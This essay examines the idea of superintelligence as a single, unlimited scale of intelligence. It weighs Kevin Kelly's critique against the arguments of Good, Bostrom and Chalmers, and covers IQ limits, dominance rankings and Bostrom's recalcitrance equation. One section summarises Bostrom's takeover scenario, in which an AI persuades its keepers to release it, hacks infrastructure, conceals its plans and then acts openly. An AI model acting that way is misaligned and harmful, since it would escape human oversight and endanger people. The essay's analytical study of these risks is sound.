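# Superintelligence as a Single, Unlimited Scale of Intelligence: The Critics, the Original Arguments and the Replies

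## The single-scale picture of superintelligence

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind, usually a machine, that would think far better than people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as an intellect whose cognitive performance greatly exceeds that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing. In 1965, Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines.

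The argument that such machines would be dangerous is that they may come to outperform people at most intellectual work, and their goals may differ from ours. If both happen, we may lose control of our future and perhaps not survive. Bill Gates, in a clip from a World Science Festival programme, said he did not think a superintelligence would necessarily always want what people want. Stephen Hawking, in the same programme, said that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

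Some critics object to how the word "intelligence" is used and leave aside the question of goals. Prominent among them are the writer Kevin Kelly and the AI researchers François Chollet and Yann LeCun. They criticize what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the linear model, on which all intelligent beings can be placed, at least roughly, on one scale from less intelligent to more. Kelly compares it to a scale of loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end and a genius near the loud end. It is then very easy to imagine raising intelligence further, like turning up the volume.

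### Four claims that travel together

That picture usually arrives with company, and the dispute is hard to follow until one takes the package apart. It holds four claims.

- One scale: intelligence is a single quantity, and every mind has some amount of it.
- Generality: a single mind can be good at many unlike kinds of work.
- No ceiling: however intelligent a mind is, there is room for a more intelligent one.
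- Sufficiency: with enough intelligence, a mind can solve any problem.

The single-scale picture consists of only two claims, that intelligence lies on a single scale and that this scale has no upper limit. Generality and sufficiency are additional assumptions, though people who picture intelligence this way often make them too.

Any of the four claims can be false while the others are true. If there is no single scale, a machine might still be superb at both proving theorems and reading people, with no common measure for the two skills and no limit to either. Generality could fail because intelligence is like horsepower, which ranks every engine even though no engine can do every other engine's job. Intelligence could likewise be a single quantity found only in specialised machines. The other claims can also survive a limit to the scale. Chess has perfect play, and ratings still rank the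 players who fall short of it. If the limit for minds were far above the best human, a general machine could still rise far above human level, and might solve any problem it met without going higher. Finally, sufficiency can fail by itself, because a mind at any point on an endless scale may still have to wait for a cell culture to grow.

Some authors accept some of the four claims and reject others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject one scale outright, but they keep a modest form of general intelligence, as the ability to reach a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. A system can have this ability to a greater or lesser degree. Kelly rejects all four claims.

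The separation matters because refuting a claim weakens only the arguments that use it. The short form of the risk argument requires machines that outperform people at most intellectual work. This means that one machine, or many working together, must have a broad range of abilities, and that some improvement beyond the human level must be possible. The short form does not include the claims that all minds fall on a single scale or that intelligence can increase without limit. The longer arguments may well depend on further claims, and finding out how much they do requires reading them.

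### Kelly's essay of April 2017

Kelly is the founding editor of *Wired* magazine and a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. He published his essay in the online magazine Backchannel on 25 April 2017 and reposted it two days later on his blog, The Technium, as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. The foundation's notice, *The AI Cargo Cult*, describes the essay as widely shared.

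Kelly was responding to audiences who, whenever he gave a talk about AI, asked whether machines would become so much smarter than us that they would take all our jobs and resources and drive us extinct. He attributed the worry partly to the famous people who shared it, including Hawking, Gates, Elon Musk, the physicist Max Tegmark and the author Sam Harris. He added that a panel of nine leading experts had recently agreed that superhuman intelligence was "inevitable and not far away".

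Kelly did not name the conference, but his description fits the superintelligence panel at the Beneficial AI meeting of January 2017. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists the panel's nine members, who included Musk, Harris, Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers. Kelly's summary is somewhat stronger than what they seem to have said. According to Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think*, a secondhand account, all nine thought superintelligence possible. Asked whether it would happen, most said yes, Bostrom said "probably" and Musk joked. Their guesses at how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take ranged from days to years. At least one panellist, the computer scientist Bart Selman, was not picturing a single scale, since he expected machines to pass people in some areas well before others, "an uneven process".

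Kelly then listed five assumptions he thought the takeover scenario depends on, and answered each with what he called a heresy. Four of these five pairs match the four claims fairly well.

| What believers assume, according to Kelly | Kelly's heresy | Claim in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless | One scale |
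| AI will be a general-purpose intelligence, like ours | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs will not be either | Generality |
| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will constrain the emulation of human thought in other media | None of the four |
| Intelligence can expand without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite | No ceiling |
| An exploding superintelligence can solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress | Sufficiency, in a weaker form |

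According to the heresy about cost, a very human-like thought process needs very human-like tissue, so it would be cheaper to make a human. This is a reason to expect machine minds to be unlike ours, but it leaves open how capable they could be. The top row of the table is also slightly mismatched, since the assumption concerns the speed of progress and the heresy concerns whether intelligence has a single scale. Kelly discusses speed later, alongside limits, and reports finding no evidence that the performance of AI systems, as of 2017, was growing exponentially, as opposed to the resources going into them.

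Kelly concedes more than his title suggests. He writes that he could be wrong, that someone might discover a universal metric for intelligence, and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity, though in his view very small, is "greater than zero". He considers superhuman AI a remote possible threat to human existence, worth thinking about as an asteroid strike is, but he does not want it to steer policy. He shares the aim of building friendly AIs with values that match ours. He also expects artificial minds to exceed us "in many dimensions", and denies only that any one of them will do everything better than we do. His long list of minds that might one day exist includes one that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one still, and this is roughly the process that believers in superintelligence have in mind.

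These concessions are hard to reconcile with his opening heresy. If "smarter than humans" were meaningless, he could not assign it even a small probability. A more defensible reading is that the phrase is vague, that nobody has a good measure for it, and that Kelly thinks the most dramatic things people mean by it are unlikely. That position is arguable, but it depends on an estimate of likelihood, so Kelly has to weigh the evidence. At the time, Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* found his case unconvincing and said that machines would almost certainly surpass us eventually.

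Kelly still holds that intelligence is a compound. In a later piece, *Three Modes of Cognition*, he proposes three ingredients of a human-like mind: reasoning from knowledge, a sense of the physical world, and continuous memory and learning. He says large language models have the knowledge part, and calls it "a type of super-smartness".

### Rankings, scalars and dominance

Participants in this debate conflate three notions of "more intelligent", two of which are a ranking and a scalar. A ranking puts things in order but does not specify how far apart they are. A scalar is a quantity that a single number can express, such as height, so we can ask how much more of it one thing has than another. Every scalar gives a ranking, but a ranking alone does not show how much of the quantity each thing has.

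The difference between ranking intelligences and measuring them matters for claims of exponential growth. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a curve of rising intelligence needs an ordering of intelligences on its vertical axis, or else whatever is growing exponentially isn't intelligence. It also needs amounts, because Kelly takes exponential growth to mean that AI doubles in power at some regular interval. If four successive machines are each better than the one before, labelling them 1, 2, 3 and 4 makes progress look steady, while labelling them 1, 2, 4 and 8 makes it look explosive. Both sets of labels fit the same ranking, so we can't tell from the ranking which description is right.

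Comparing systems by dominance doesn't require combining their abilities into a single number. One system dominates another if it is at least as good at every task under consideration and better at some. Suppose arithmetic and conversation are each scored out of ten, and a person gets 3 and 9 while a pocket calculator gets 10 and 0. Neither dominates the other, so which one scores higher overall depends on how the tasks are weighted. The person wins by an average of 6 to 5 if both tasks count equally, but the calculator wins by 7.5 to 4.5 if arithmetic counts three times as much as conversation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see this problem in any single score for general intelligence, because for every way of weighting the tasks there is another, about as plausible, that gives a very different result. A machine that scored 10 and 10 would dominate both the person and the calculator, and would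 beat them on any weighting that gives each task some weight.

Bostrom's definition does not quite require dominance over people, because the word "virtually" allows a superintelligence to be worse than us at a few things. Kelly's forecast, that no single entity will do everything we do better, rules out dominance over the whole range of human abilities. A machine that beat people at nearly everything but failed at a handful of tasks would fit both his forecast and Bostrom's definition.

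### Why IQ does not extend upward

Psychologists construct IQ scores in a way that rules out an enormous IQ, even for a superintelligence. It is natural to imagine a superintelligence as having one, since people usually use IQ when they want a number for intelligence.

IQ began as a ratio. Early testers estimated a child's mental age, meaning the age of the children whose performance the child matched, divided it by the child's real age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like a twenty-year-old scored 200. Warne, in *What Does an IQ of 200 Mean*, traces the famous scores above 200 either to this method or to legend. The record of 228 that Guinness once listed for Marilyn vos Savant came from a test she took at ten, which gave her a mental age of 22 years and 10 months. The ratio makes little sense for adults, because a forty-year-old who performed like an eighty-year-old would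 score 200 without being a genius.

Most modern tests dropped the ratio. IQ now expresses a person's ability relative to norms, usually the scores of people of the same age (Farmer, 2020, *Intelligence Quotient*). By convention the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, is 15, so about 95 per cent of people score between 70 and 130. An IQ of 130 places someone two standard deviations above the average for the comparison group. IQ scores don't count units of intelligence, so someone with an IQ of 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone with an IQ of 70.

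On a normal curve, the bell-shaped distribution that test designers assume, about one person in 44 has an IQ of 130 or more, and about one in 32,000 has an IQ of 160 or more. For 180, Pearson's *WISC-V Technical Report 6 Extended Norms* (2019), which covers a widely used test for children, gives one in 20 million. An IQ of 200 is (200 − 100) ÷ 15, or 6.67, standard deviations above the average, and Warne calculates that about one person in 76 billion should reach it. Because 76 billion is roughly nine times the number of people alive, the expected number of living people with such a score is about 0.1.

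IQ tests stop giving reliable scores well before that point. Pearson reports that only 16 of the 2,200 children whose results set the norms for the test obtained any composite score of 150 or higher. So few high scorers make scores at the extremes less reliable, and Farmer notes that most tests report only scores from 40 to 160. Pearson does offer extended norms for exceptionally gifted children, which draw on an extra sample of such children and run up to 210. But Warne, chief scientist at a company that sells its own IQ test, finds no norming data behind a modern score of 200, and thinks it is meaningless to ask whether a person at 200 is smarter than one at 160.

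An IQ of 10,000 would lie 660 standard deviations above the average. On the normal curve, the probability of such a score is one in a number with more than 94,000 digits. An IQ score gets its meaning from comparison with a population, and no possible population could provide that comparison here, so the score would measure nothing.

This is a limit of IQ as a measure, and something could still be far more capable than a person. Suppose that adults average 170 centimetres in height, with a standard deviation of 10. A giraffe five metres tall is then 33 standard deviations above the human average, and calculating how rare a person of that height would be gives a figure as absurd as the one for the machine. The giraffe is still five metres tall, because height has a unit that doesn't depend on how tall other people are. IQ has no such unit, so the size of a machine's lead over people has to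 come from some other measure, such as its results on particular tasks.

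## What the original arguments said and where they used a single scale

Kelly's heresies damage the risk argument only if it relies on what he denies. A single scale of intelligence can appear in the original texts in a definition, as an illustration, or as a premise that the conclusion depends on. If minds do not lie on one scale, using it as an illustration is misleading, but using it as a premise breaks the argument.

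### The definitions

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, called a machine ultraintelligent if it "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". To meet this definition, a machine must be far better than the best person at each intellectual activity. This can be checked one activity at a time, without adding up the results.

Good also knew that people and computers had different strengths. In a remark collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he says that machines are ahead in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, while people are ahead in imagination. He compares them on separate abilities there and gives neither an overall score.

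Bostrom (2014), in the book *Superintelligence*, relaxed the requirement from all activities to "virtually all domains of interest" and called the definition tentative. It excludes the chess program Deep Fritz, which is smart only at chess. Bostrom (2009), an essay also titled *Superintelligence*, was closer to Good. There he required a machine to vastly outperform the best human brains in "every significant cognitive domain", and by intelligence he meant a "panoply of cognitive capacities", including creativity, social intuition and wisdom. The book's weaker wording suits his wider theory better because, as MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out, he expected a self-improving AI to prioritize skills like electrical engineering over skills like impressionist painting.

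Words such as "far" and "greatly" require some measure of how large a difference is, but each domain can have its own measure. One could compare forecasters by their error rates and mathematicians by the problems they solve, without any way to convert one measure into the other.

Bostrom called his own definition of superintelligence "still quite vague" and described three forms. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. His example is a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 such people would be alive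 there at once. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

Bostrom wrote that there "may be no definite ordering" of these forms by what each could do directly, although he thought quality the most capable "in some vague sense". Speed helps most with long chains of steps that must be done in order, and numbers help most with work that a group can divide. He argued that each form could eventually build the others, and that their indirect reach is therefore the same. The Technium offers Kelly's list of possible minds as a better picture than Bostrom's. The list includes a mind like ours but faster and a global supermind of millions of dumb minds, but Bostrom's book had already described minds of both kinds.

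The quality form does bring a scale into the definitions. Bostrom describes it as intelligence at least as superior to ours as ours is to that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. This comparison assumes that the gaps between levels of intelligence have sizes. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, says it is not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor, since there are different ways to improve it.

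Bostrom himself calls quality "a somewhat murky concept", and he gives a second explanation that doesn't require measuring how far apart minds are. Some people cannot recognise a simple tune, though their minds work normally in most other respects. He infers that ordinary talents depend on specialised brain circuits as well as on general intelligence. There may then be talents that no human has, and a mind with some of them could do things we cannot, much as we can do things that apes without language cannot.

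In blog posts from 2008, the AI theorist Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimisation power, the ability to steer events towards outcomes one prefers. One ranks all the possible outcomes by preference, finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one that came about, and counts how many times the whole must be halved to reach that fraction. If one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good, that makes ten halvings, or ten bits. Yudkowsky then defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation, which means reaching goals with few resources and in many kinds of environment. A person, for example, can learn to build both hives like those of bees and dams like those of beavers.

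This definition produces numbers, but each one applies only to a particular set of outcomes and a particular ranking of them. A chess program may show many bits of optimisation when playing chess and none when cooking. To give the program a single score, someone has to decide how much each environment counts, as the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did in a 2007 formula.

### The chart and the two baselines

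The line Kelly attacks appears in a chart by Bostrom, which places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein in order along one axis, with an arrow for AI. Bostrom took the idea from Yudkowsky, whom he quotes. Yudkowsky complained that we treat the village idiot and Einstein as the two ends of the scale, when they are "nearly indistinguishable points on the scale of minds-in-general". People might therefore still call an AI dumb as it slowly passes the mouse and the chimpanzee, and then see it cross the small gap between the least and the most intelligent human in a month or so.

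In The Technium, Kelly likens a chart like this to the old ladder of being, with lower animals on the rungs beneath us. He objects that every living species has evolved for the same three billion years, so none is more evolved than another. Erik Hoel also starts from Bostrom's chart in *superintelligence is a free lunch*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He calls the view behind the chart "deistic" because it treats intelligence as effectively a single variable, with rocks at one end and godlike AI at the other.

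The critics are right that the drawing shows one axis with no unit. But Bostrom writes in the caption that building a machine with the general smartness of a village idiot will almost certainly be harder, and take longer, than improving it until it is much smarter than any human. A long gap on the chart therefore means a lot of engineering. One could make the same forecast without the chart by saying that machines will need little time to get from tasks that nearly every adult can do to tasks that no adult can.

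The chart illustrates that forecast but gives no evidence for it. Chess offers a little evidence against it. Princeton CITP plotted the ratings of computer chess players from the 1980s onwards and found a remarkably straight line over more than thirty years. Computers progressed steadily through the human range and overtook the human world champion. This evidence is limited because chess is a narrow skill and chess programs do not design their successors.

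Bostrom's argument relies more on a second diagram, which plots the capability of the best AI system against time. A horizontal line marks the human baseline, which Bostrom defines as what a representative adult can do with the information and technology of a developed country. A higher line, the civilization baseline, marks the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. The takeoff begins when a machine roughly matches the human baseline and ends when it is vastly above the civilization baseline.

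A machine that is better than people at some skills and worse at others has no obvious place on this diagram. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, from the same series of online discussions, says that if "human-level" meant matching people at every skill, the first machine to qualify would be much better than people at many skills and would look "very super-human". The alternative is to let a machine's strengths make up for its weaknesses, which requires somebody to decide how much weight each skill gets.

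In one of his examples, Bostrom combines different abilities into a single level of intelligence. He imagines a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at computer speed. It thinks much faster than an adult and remembers much more, but knows much less, and he suggests that the net effect might be roughly human problem-solving ability. Within weeks, the machine has read the whole Library of Congress and is at least weakly superintelligent. Most of the example would still hold without the combined level, because a fast reader that had mastered a great library could do things no person can, whatever level one assigned it beforehand.

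Bostrom's argument about speed depends on the baselines, because they fix when the takeoff starts and ends. If there is no overall level of intelligence, each ability reaches human level on its own date, and those dates may be decades apart. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) rely less on baselines. They define the intelligence explosion as human-level AI leading, fairly rapidly, to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of humanity as a whole. This definition still requires an explanation of "human-level", but it describes the end of the process by what the systems can do.

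### An IQ of 6,455, and six superpowers

In his sixth chapter, Bostrom rejects both IQ and Elo chess ratings as measures of how intelligent a machine is. He imagines a future AI with an IQ of 6,455 and writes, "We would have no idea of what such an AI could actually do." IQ scores are informative about people because we know how they correlate with success at school and in demanding jobs, but we have no such knowledge about the machine. The AI might not even have the general intelligence of a normal adult, since a bundle of special-purpose programs for solving test questions could produce the same score.

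He is just as doubtful about measures designed for machines. He says they might be useful to science, but a superhuman score would not show what a system could achieve in practice. Instead of using a score, he lists six tasks and says that a system has a superpower if it sufficiently excels at one of them.

| Task | What a system that excelled at it could do |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improve its own intelligence |
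| Strategizing | Reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Recruit human helpers, or persuade its keepers to release it |
| Hacking | Take over computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Create military forces and surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy influence, services and hardware |

Bostrom's scenario of an AI takeover depends on these abilities. The machine improves itself, plans, conceals what it is doing, gains resources and then acts openly. Each stage requires success at particular tasks, so a reader who thinks that minds have no common measure can still ask whether a machine could find security flaws or win people's trust.

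The list has weaknesses. "Sufficiently excels" sets no threshold, and every item is a bundle of skills. The name of the first superpower, intelligence amplification, also implies that intelligence is a single quantity that can be increased, though the skills Bostrom lists under it are more concrete, beginning with AI programming. He says it is unclear whether a machine could have some superpowers and lack the others for long. He can imagine an engineering AI with no skill in other areas, but thinks it might need a broad understanding of the world to interpret requests and deal with unexpected faults.

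*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an outside reconstruction of the book as an argument map, gives the list of superpowers a central place. It sets out the case that a superintelligence explosion could plausibly end in human extinction. One premise is that the machine would be able to control any resources on Earth, and another is that a system's abilities do not determine its final goals. Neither premise mentions a scale of intelligence, but the conclusion and the premise about control both use the word "superintelligence", which a reader could interpret using either the list or the chart.

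### Good's explosion argument, step by step

Good packed his argument into a few sentences. Written out with the reasons it needs, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore better than any person at designing machines.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine can design one better than itself.
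5. The new machine is a better designer in its turn, and the process repeats.
6. The result is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to ...". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes this condition, but MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends its quotation just before it, and so leaves out Good's own reference to the danger.

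The first three steps don't require a scale. Step 1 is a definition, step 2 is plainly true, and step 3 follows from them. Step 4 requires some room for improvement, because nobody can improve on the best possible design, but that room can be limited.

The word "better" in the fifth step is ambiguous. A new machine might be better because it is cheaper or more reliable, but no better at designing machines, and then the chain stops. The argument works only if "better" means the same thing each time, namely better at designing machines that are themselves better at design. This ranks machines by one ability, and such a ranking could exist even if there were none for minds in general.

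An explosion also requires gains that do not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first redesign raises design ability by 10 points on some agreed test, the next by 5, the next by 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before it, yet the total gain never reaches 20 points. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the steps of his argument do not justify that certainty.

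His definition also requires more than his argument needs. A machine that was bad at poetry and at consoling a friend, but better than anyone at designing AI systems, could start the same chain. Good's premise that the machine surpasses people at everything can therefore be replaced with a capability-based claim, that a machine can do AI research better than people can. The conclusion is then weaker too. Unless something connects design to other abilities, a machine that started out ahead only in design might lead to a long line of machines that are brilliant at design and have no talent for anything else.

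Bostrom proposes that a system good enough at intelligence amplification can notice that it lacks another skill, such as political skill, and build a new component to supply it. This route does not require a single quantity that raises all abilities together, but it does assume that the system can find a method for building the missing skill and get whatever data and experience the skill requires.

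### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom wrote that the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort put into improving a system, whether by its human engineers or by the system itself. (Yudkowsky used the same term for a different quantity, which he measured in bits.) Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so a system with high recalcitrance improves only slightly even with a lot of work.

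In symbols, dI/dt = O/R, where I is the system's intelligence, O the optimisation power and R the recalcitrance. Bostrom works through a case in which the machine does all the work of improving itself and applies all its intelligence to it, so that O = I. If recalcitrance stays at a constant value k, then dI/dt = I/k, which means the machine improves faster as it becomes more intelligent. Its intelligence grows exponentially, as I = Ae^(t/k), where A is its intelligence at the start.

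Suppose that recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, so that R = kI. Then dI/dt = I/(kI) = 1/k. The machine still applies all its growing intelligence to improving itself, but the difficulty of improvement rises by the same factor as its intelligence, so growth is linear. Other assumptions give other growth curves. Every machine in the table starts with intelligence and recalcitrance both equal to 1, and time is in years.

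| Year | R stays constant | R rises as the square root of I | R rises in proportion to I | R rises as the square of I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 4 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 25 | 9 | 4.1 |

The machine improves itself in all four columns, and none of them has an upper limit, but only the first looks like an explosion. So neither self-improvement nor a scale with no upper limit is enough to produce one.

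Bostrom also considers the case where recalcitrance falls as the machine improves. In his example, a steady effort by people has been doubling the system's capacity every 18 months. Once the machine can contribute as much to its own improvement as they do, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and after 17.9 months capacity has grown a thousandfold. In the model, it becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom adds that the assumption would fail as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. So even the most explosive growth in the book is bounded, and his argument does not include the claim that intelligence can grow without limit.

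The argument needs amounts of intelligence, because a ranking of machines fits explosive and steady growth equally well. Replacing each figure in the first column of the table with its natural logarithm turns exponential growth into linear growth, but leaves the machines and their order unchanged. Bostrom gives no unit that would settle whether to use the original figures or their logarithms, and says that the equation is "merely qualitative" until somebody specifies how to quantify its terms.

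The chess record has the same ambiguity. Princeton CITP reports that ratings rose in a straight line while computing power and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially, which looks like steeply rising recalcitrance. But a lead of 100 rating points means winning about 64 per cent of the time, or odds of roughly 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies those odds by 1.8. Steady growth in rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. According to The Technium, the futurist Ray Kurzweil similarly told Kelly that in AI generally, each additional level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so levels arrive at a steady pace.

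The time between two achievements does not depend on how we number the intelligence scale. If one machine can do the work of a junior programmer and a successor two years later can run a research laboratory, the gap is two years whatever scores we give the two machines. That time is also what matters for safety, because the practical difference between a fast and a slow takeoff is how long people have to react.

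Bostrom's reasons for expecting a short interval are mostly concrete. Once the software works, its owners could buy more computers and run more copies, or let it read what people have already written. These reasons are open to dispute, but they do not depend on the equation or on the scale, which is a working premise in his calculation of speed. He concedes that nobody knows the shape of the recalcitrance curve around the human level, and that a slow takeoff remains possible.

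### Chalmers removes the word "intelligence"

Thorstad (2024) lists the philosopher David Chalmers with Good and Bostrom among the defenders of the idea. Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) argues that human-level AI would lead to AI beyond the human level, and then to AI far beyond it. Its main premise is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Critics could object that intelligence is not a single quantity that can increase, so Chalmers restated the argument without assuming that it is.

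The restated version starts with any cognitive capacity, which he calls G. We must be able to create systems with more G than we have. G must also be self-amplifying, which means that a system with more of it is proportionately better at creating systems that have it. If both conditions hold, and no disaster, decision or other obstacle gets in the way, G will grow from one generation of machines to the next. Finally, G must correlate with some other capacity we care about, H, so that H grows as G does.

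G could be skill at AI research, and H could be skill at planning or persuasion. The argument doesn't require that the same quantity explain both, or that an octopus have a definite amount of either. Chalmers needs a scale only for G, the ability that drives the process, because "proportionate" makes sense only if G comes in amounts.

In his version, the correlation between G and H is hard to establish. One capacity can grow without another, as when pocket calculators became vastly better at arithmetic but no better at conversation. Showing that G and H are correlated in people would not be enough, because machines' abilities need not be correlated in the same way. The evidence would have to come from machines, and separately for each H. An improvement in research skill might carry over to hacking, which is also largely programming, but help much less with plumbing.

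### Objections from Chiang and Vinding

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued against the idea of self-improvement in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. He observed that plenty of people have IQs of 130 and a smaller number have 160, yet none of them has been able to raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100. If being highly intelligent doesn't enable us to make someone else moderately intelligent, he argued, we have little reason to think that an intelligent machine could make a more intelligent one.

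Bostrom largely agrees with Chiang about brains. He reviews diet, education, drugs and genetic selection as ways of improving human intelligence, and finds that progress by these methods is fairly hard. He expects machines to be different because engineers can edit software, test a change quickly and copy the result, which nobody can do with a brain. Chiang is right that people of ordinary intelligence can't raise one another's IQs, but they have been making AI systems more capable for decades.

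Chiang's better example is the compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can run. An improved compiler can translate its own source code, and the new copy will run faster, but repeating the process brings no further gain. The compiler improves itself once and then stops, an outcome Good ruled out when he wrote "unquestionably". Chiang's example shows that anyone defending Good's argument has to give some reason to expect a second and third round of improvement. It does not show that AI research will also stop after one round, since researchers can look for new methods and a compiler only applies the ones it has.

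Chiang believes that civilisations repeatedly improve themselves through inventions such as writing and better notation, but that a lone individual cannot do so. This objection is weaker than it seems, because people could copy a program a million times and the copies could work together. Bostrom's collective superintelligence is a society of this kind.

In *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016), the philosopher Magnus Vinding argued that people use "intelligence" to mean both the mental abilities of a brain and the ability to achieve goals in the world. Humans' ability to achieve goals depends on their tools, hands, institutions and inherited knowledge as well as their brains. Someone who argues that a more intelligent machine would have more power, because intelligence gave humans power over the planet, may be switching between the two meanings.

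Vinding's objection partly applies to Bostrom. He calls our slightly larger set of mental faculties the main reason for human dominance, although he adds that they work by letting us pass on and accumulate culture. An isolated genius from the Stone Age could not have made a transistor. His human baseline does include tools, since it is an adult who can use modern technology, and the civilization baseline covers everyone together. The premise about machine design answers Vinding's objection only if it covers the whole process of making better AI, including chips, electricity and time for experiments. A system whose only advantage over human researchers is better ideas might still have to wait for the same computers.

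### How much automating AI research would speed it up

Once Good's premise is reduced to the claim that machines can do AI research, it can be partly true, because machines might do some of the work while people do the rest. Suppose machines did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the remaining three quarters at their usual pace, one task after another. Research would then go 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33, times as fast. It would go 10 times as fast if machines did 90 per cent of the work, and 100 times as fast if they did 99 per cent. Most of the acceleration comes from the last few tasks to be automated. If judging which results are worth having is one of those tasks, the machines' share could rise for a long time before research became dramatically faster.

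Even complete automation of AI research would not establish the recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation, meaning how hard it is to make the system more intelligent. When a machine's own intelligence supplies all the optimisation power, the time it takes to double is proportional to recalcitrance. If AI research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, each doubling takes longer than the last, even with no humans holding up the process. The share of research that machines do is evidence about the effort going in. Finding out whether the feedback would sustain itself also requires measuring how much improvement a fixed amount of research produces, and whether that improvement is shrinking.

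## Whether minds can be ranked without a single scale

The first of Kelly's heresies is that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Kelly reaches it in three steps:

1. Intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of cognition, such as deduction, spatial reasoning, emotional intelligence and short-term memory, and a mind can have more or less of each.
2. Animals have such different mixtures that nobody can arrange them in one order, from least to most intelligent.
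3. The phrase "smarter than humans" therefore means nothing.

If intelligence were a single quantity, Kelly argues, we should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, and he knows of no scientific evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, though many of its other abilities are much weaker than ours. Kelly calls a pocket calculator "a genius in math", and a search engine stores every word on six billion web pages. We don't call the search engine superhuman, he says, because we can do many things better than it can. He expects people to call a future system "smarter" when it solves problems we can't, but he thinks "different" would be the accurate word.

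Kelly's examples of the squirrel and the calculator are good evidence that cognition comes in many kinds. He has less support for his claim that minds cannot be ranked, since he reports only that nobody has a measure that would put the animals in order. He allows that they might all have the same general intelligence, which he says no one has measured.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires that we can call one mind smarter than another only if all minds can be ranked in a single order. We don't require this of other comparisons. An athlete who runs faster, jumps higher and throws further than a rival is the better all-round athlete, even though nobody can say whether a great sprinter is a better athlete than a great weightlifter.

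### Three systems and three tasks

Suppose three AI systems, A, B and C, take tests in programming, negotiating and planning, each marked out of ten. The last three columns give each system's average when the tests count equally, when programming counts for 60 per cent, and when negotiating counts for 60 per cent. In the last two cases, the other tests count for 20 per cent each.

| System | Programming | Negotiating | Planning | Equal weights | Mostly programming | Mostly negotiating |
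|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5 | 5.33 | 6.8 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

C dominates B because it scores one point higher on every test. C's weighted average is also one point higher whatever positive weights we choose, so we can call C smarter than B without deciding how much each skill is worth.

A and C have no such fixed order. C wins by 6 to 5.33 when the tests count equally, but A wins by 6.8 to 6 when programming counts for most. If negotiating and planning split the remaining weight equally, A overtakes C once programming counts for more than about 45 per cent of the total. "A is smarter than C" is therefore incomplete until we know how much each test counts, just as "this car is better than that one" is incomplete until we know whether the buyer wants speed or space.

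There are six ways to rank three systems without ties. Changing the weights in this example can produce only three of them, and C ranks above B in all three.

The marking scheme can change the ranking, as the weights can. Suppose an examiner gives A's programming 7 instead of 9, which still leaves A the best programmer. With equal weights, A's average drops from 5.33 to 4.67, and A falls behind B. C is still ahead of B, because dominance depends only on which system did better at each task, not on the margin. Judging each system by its worst result would put C first and A last, and judging each by its best result would put A first. Neither rule would put B above C.

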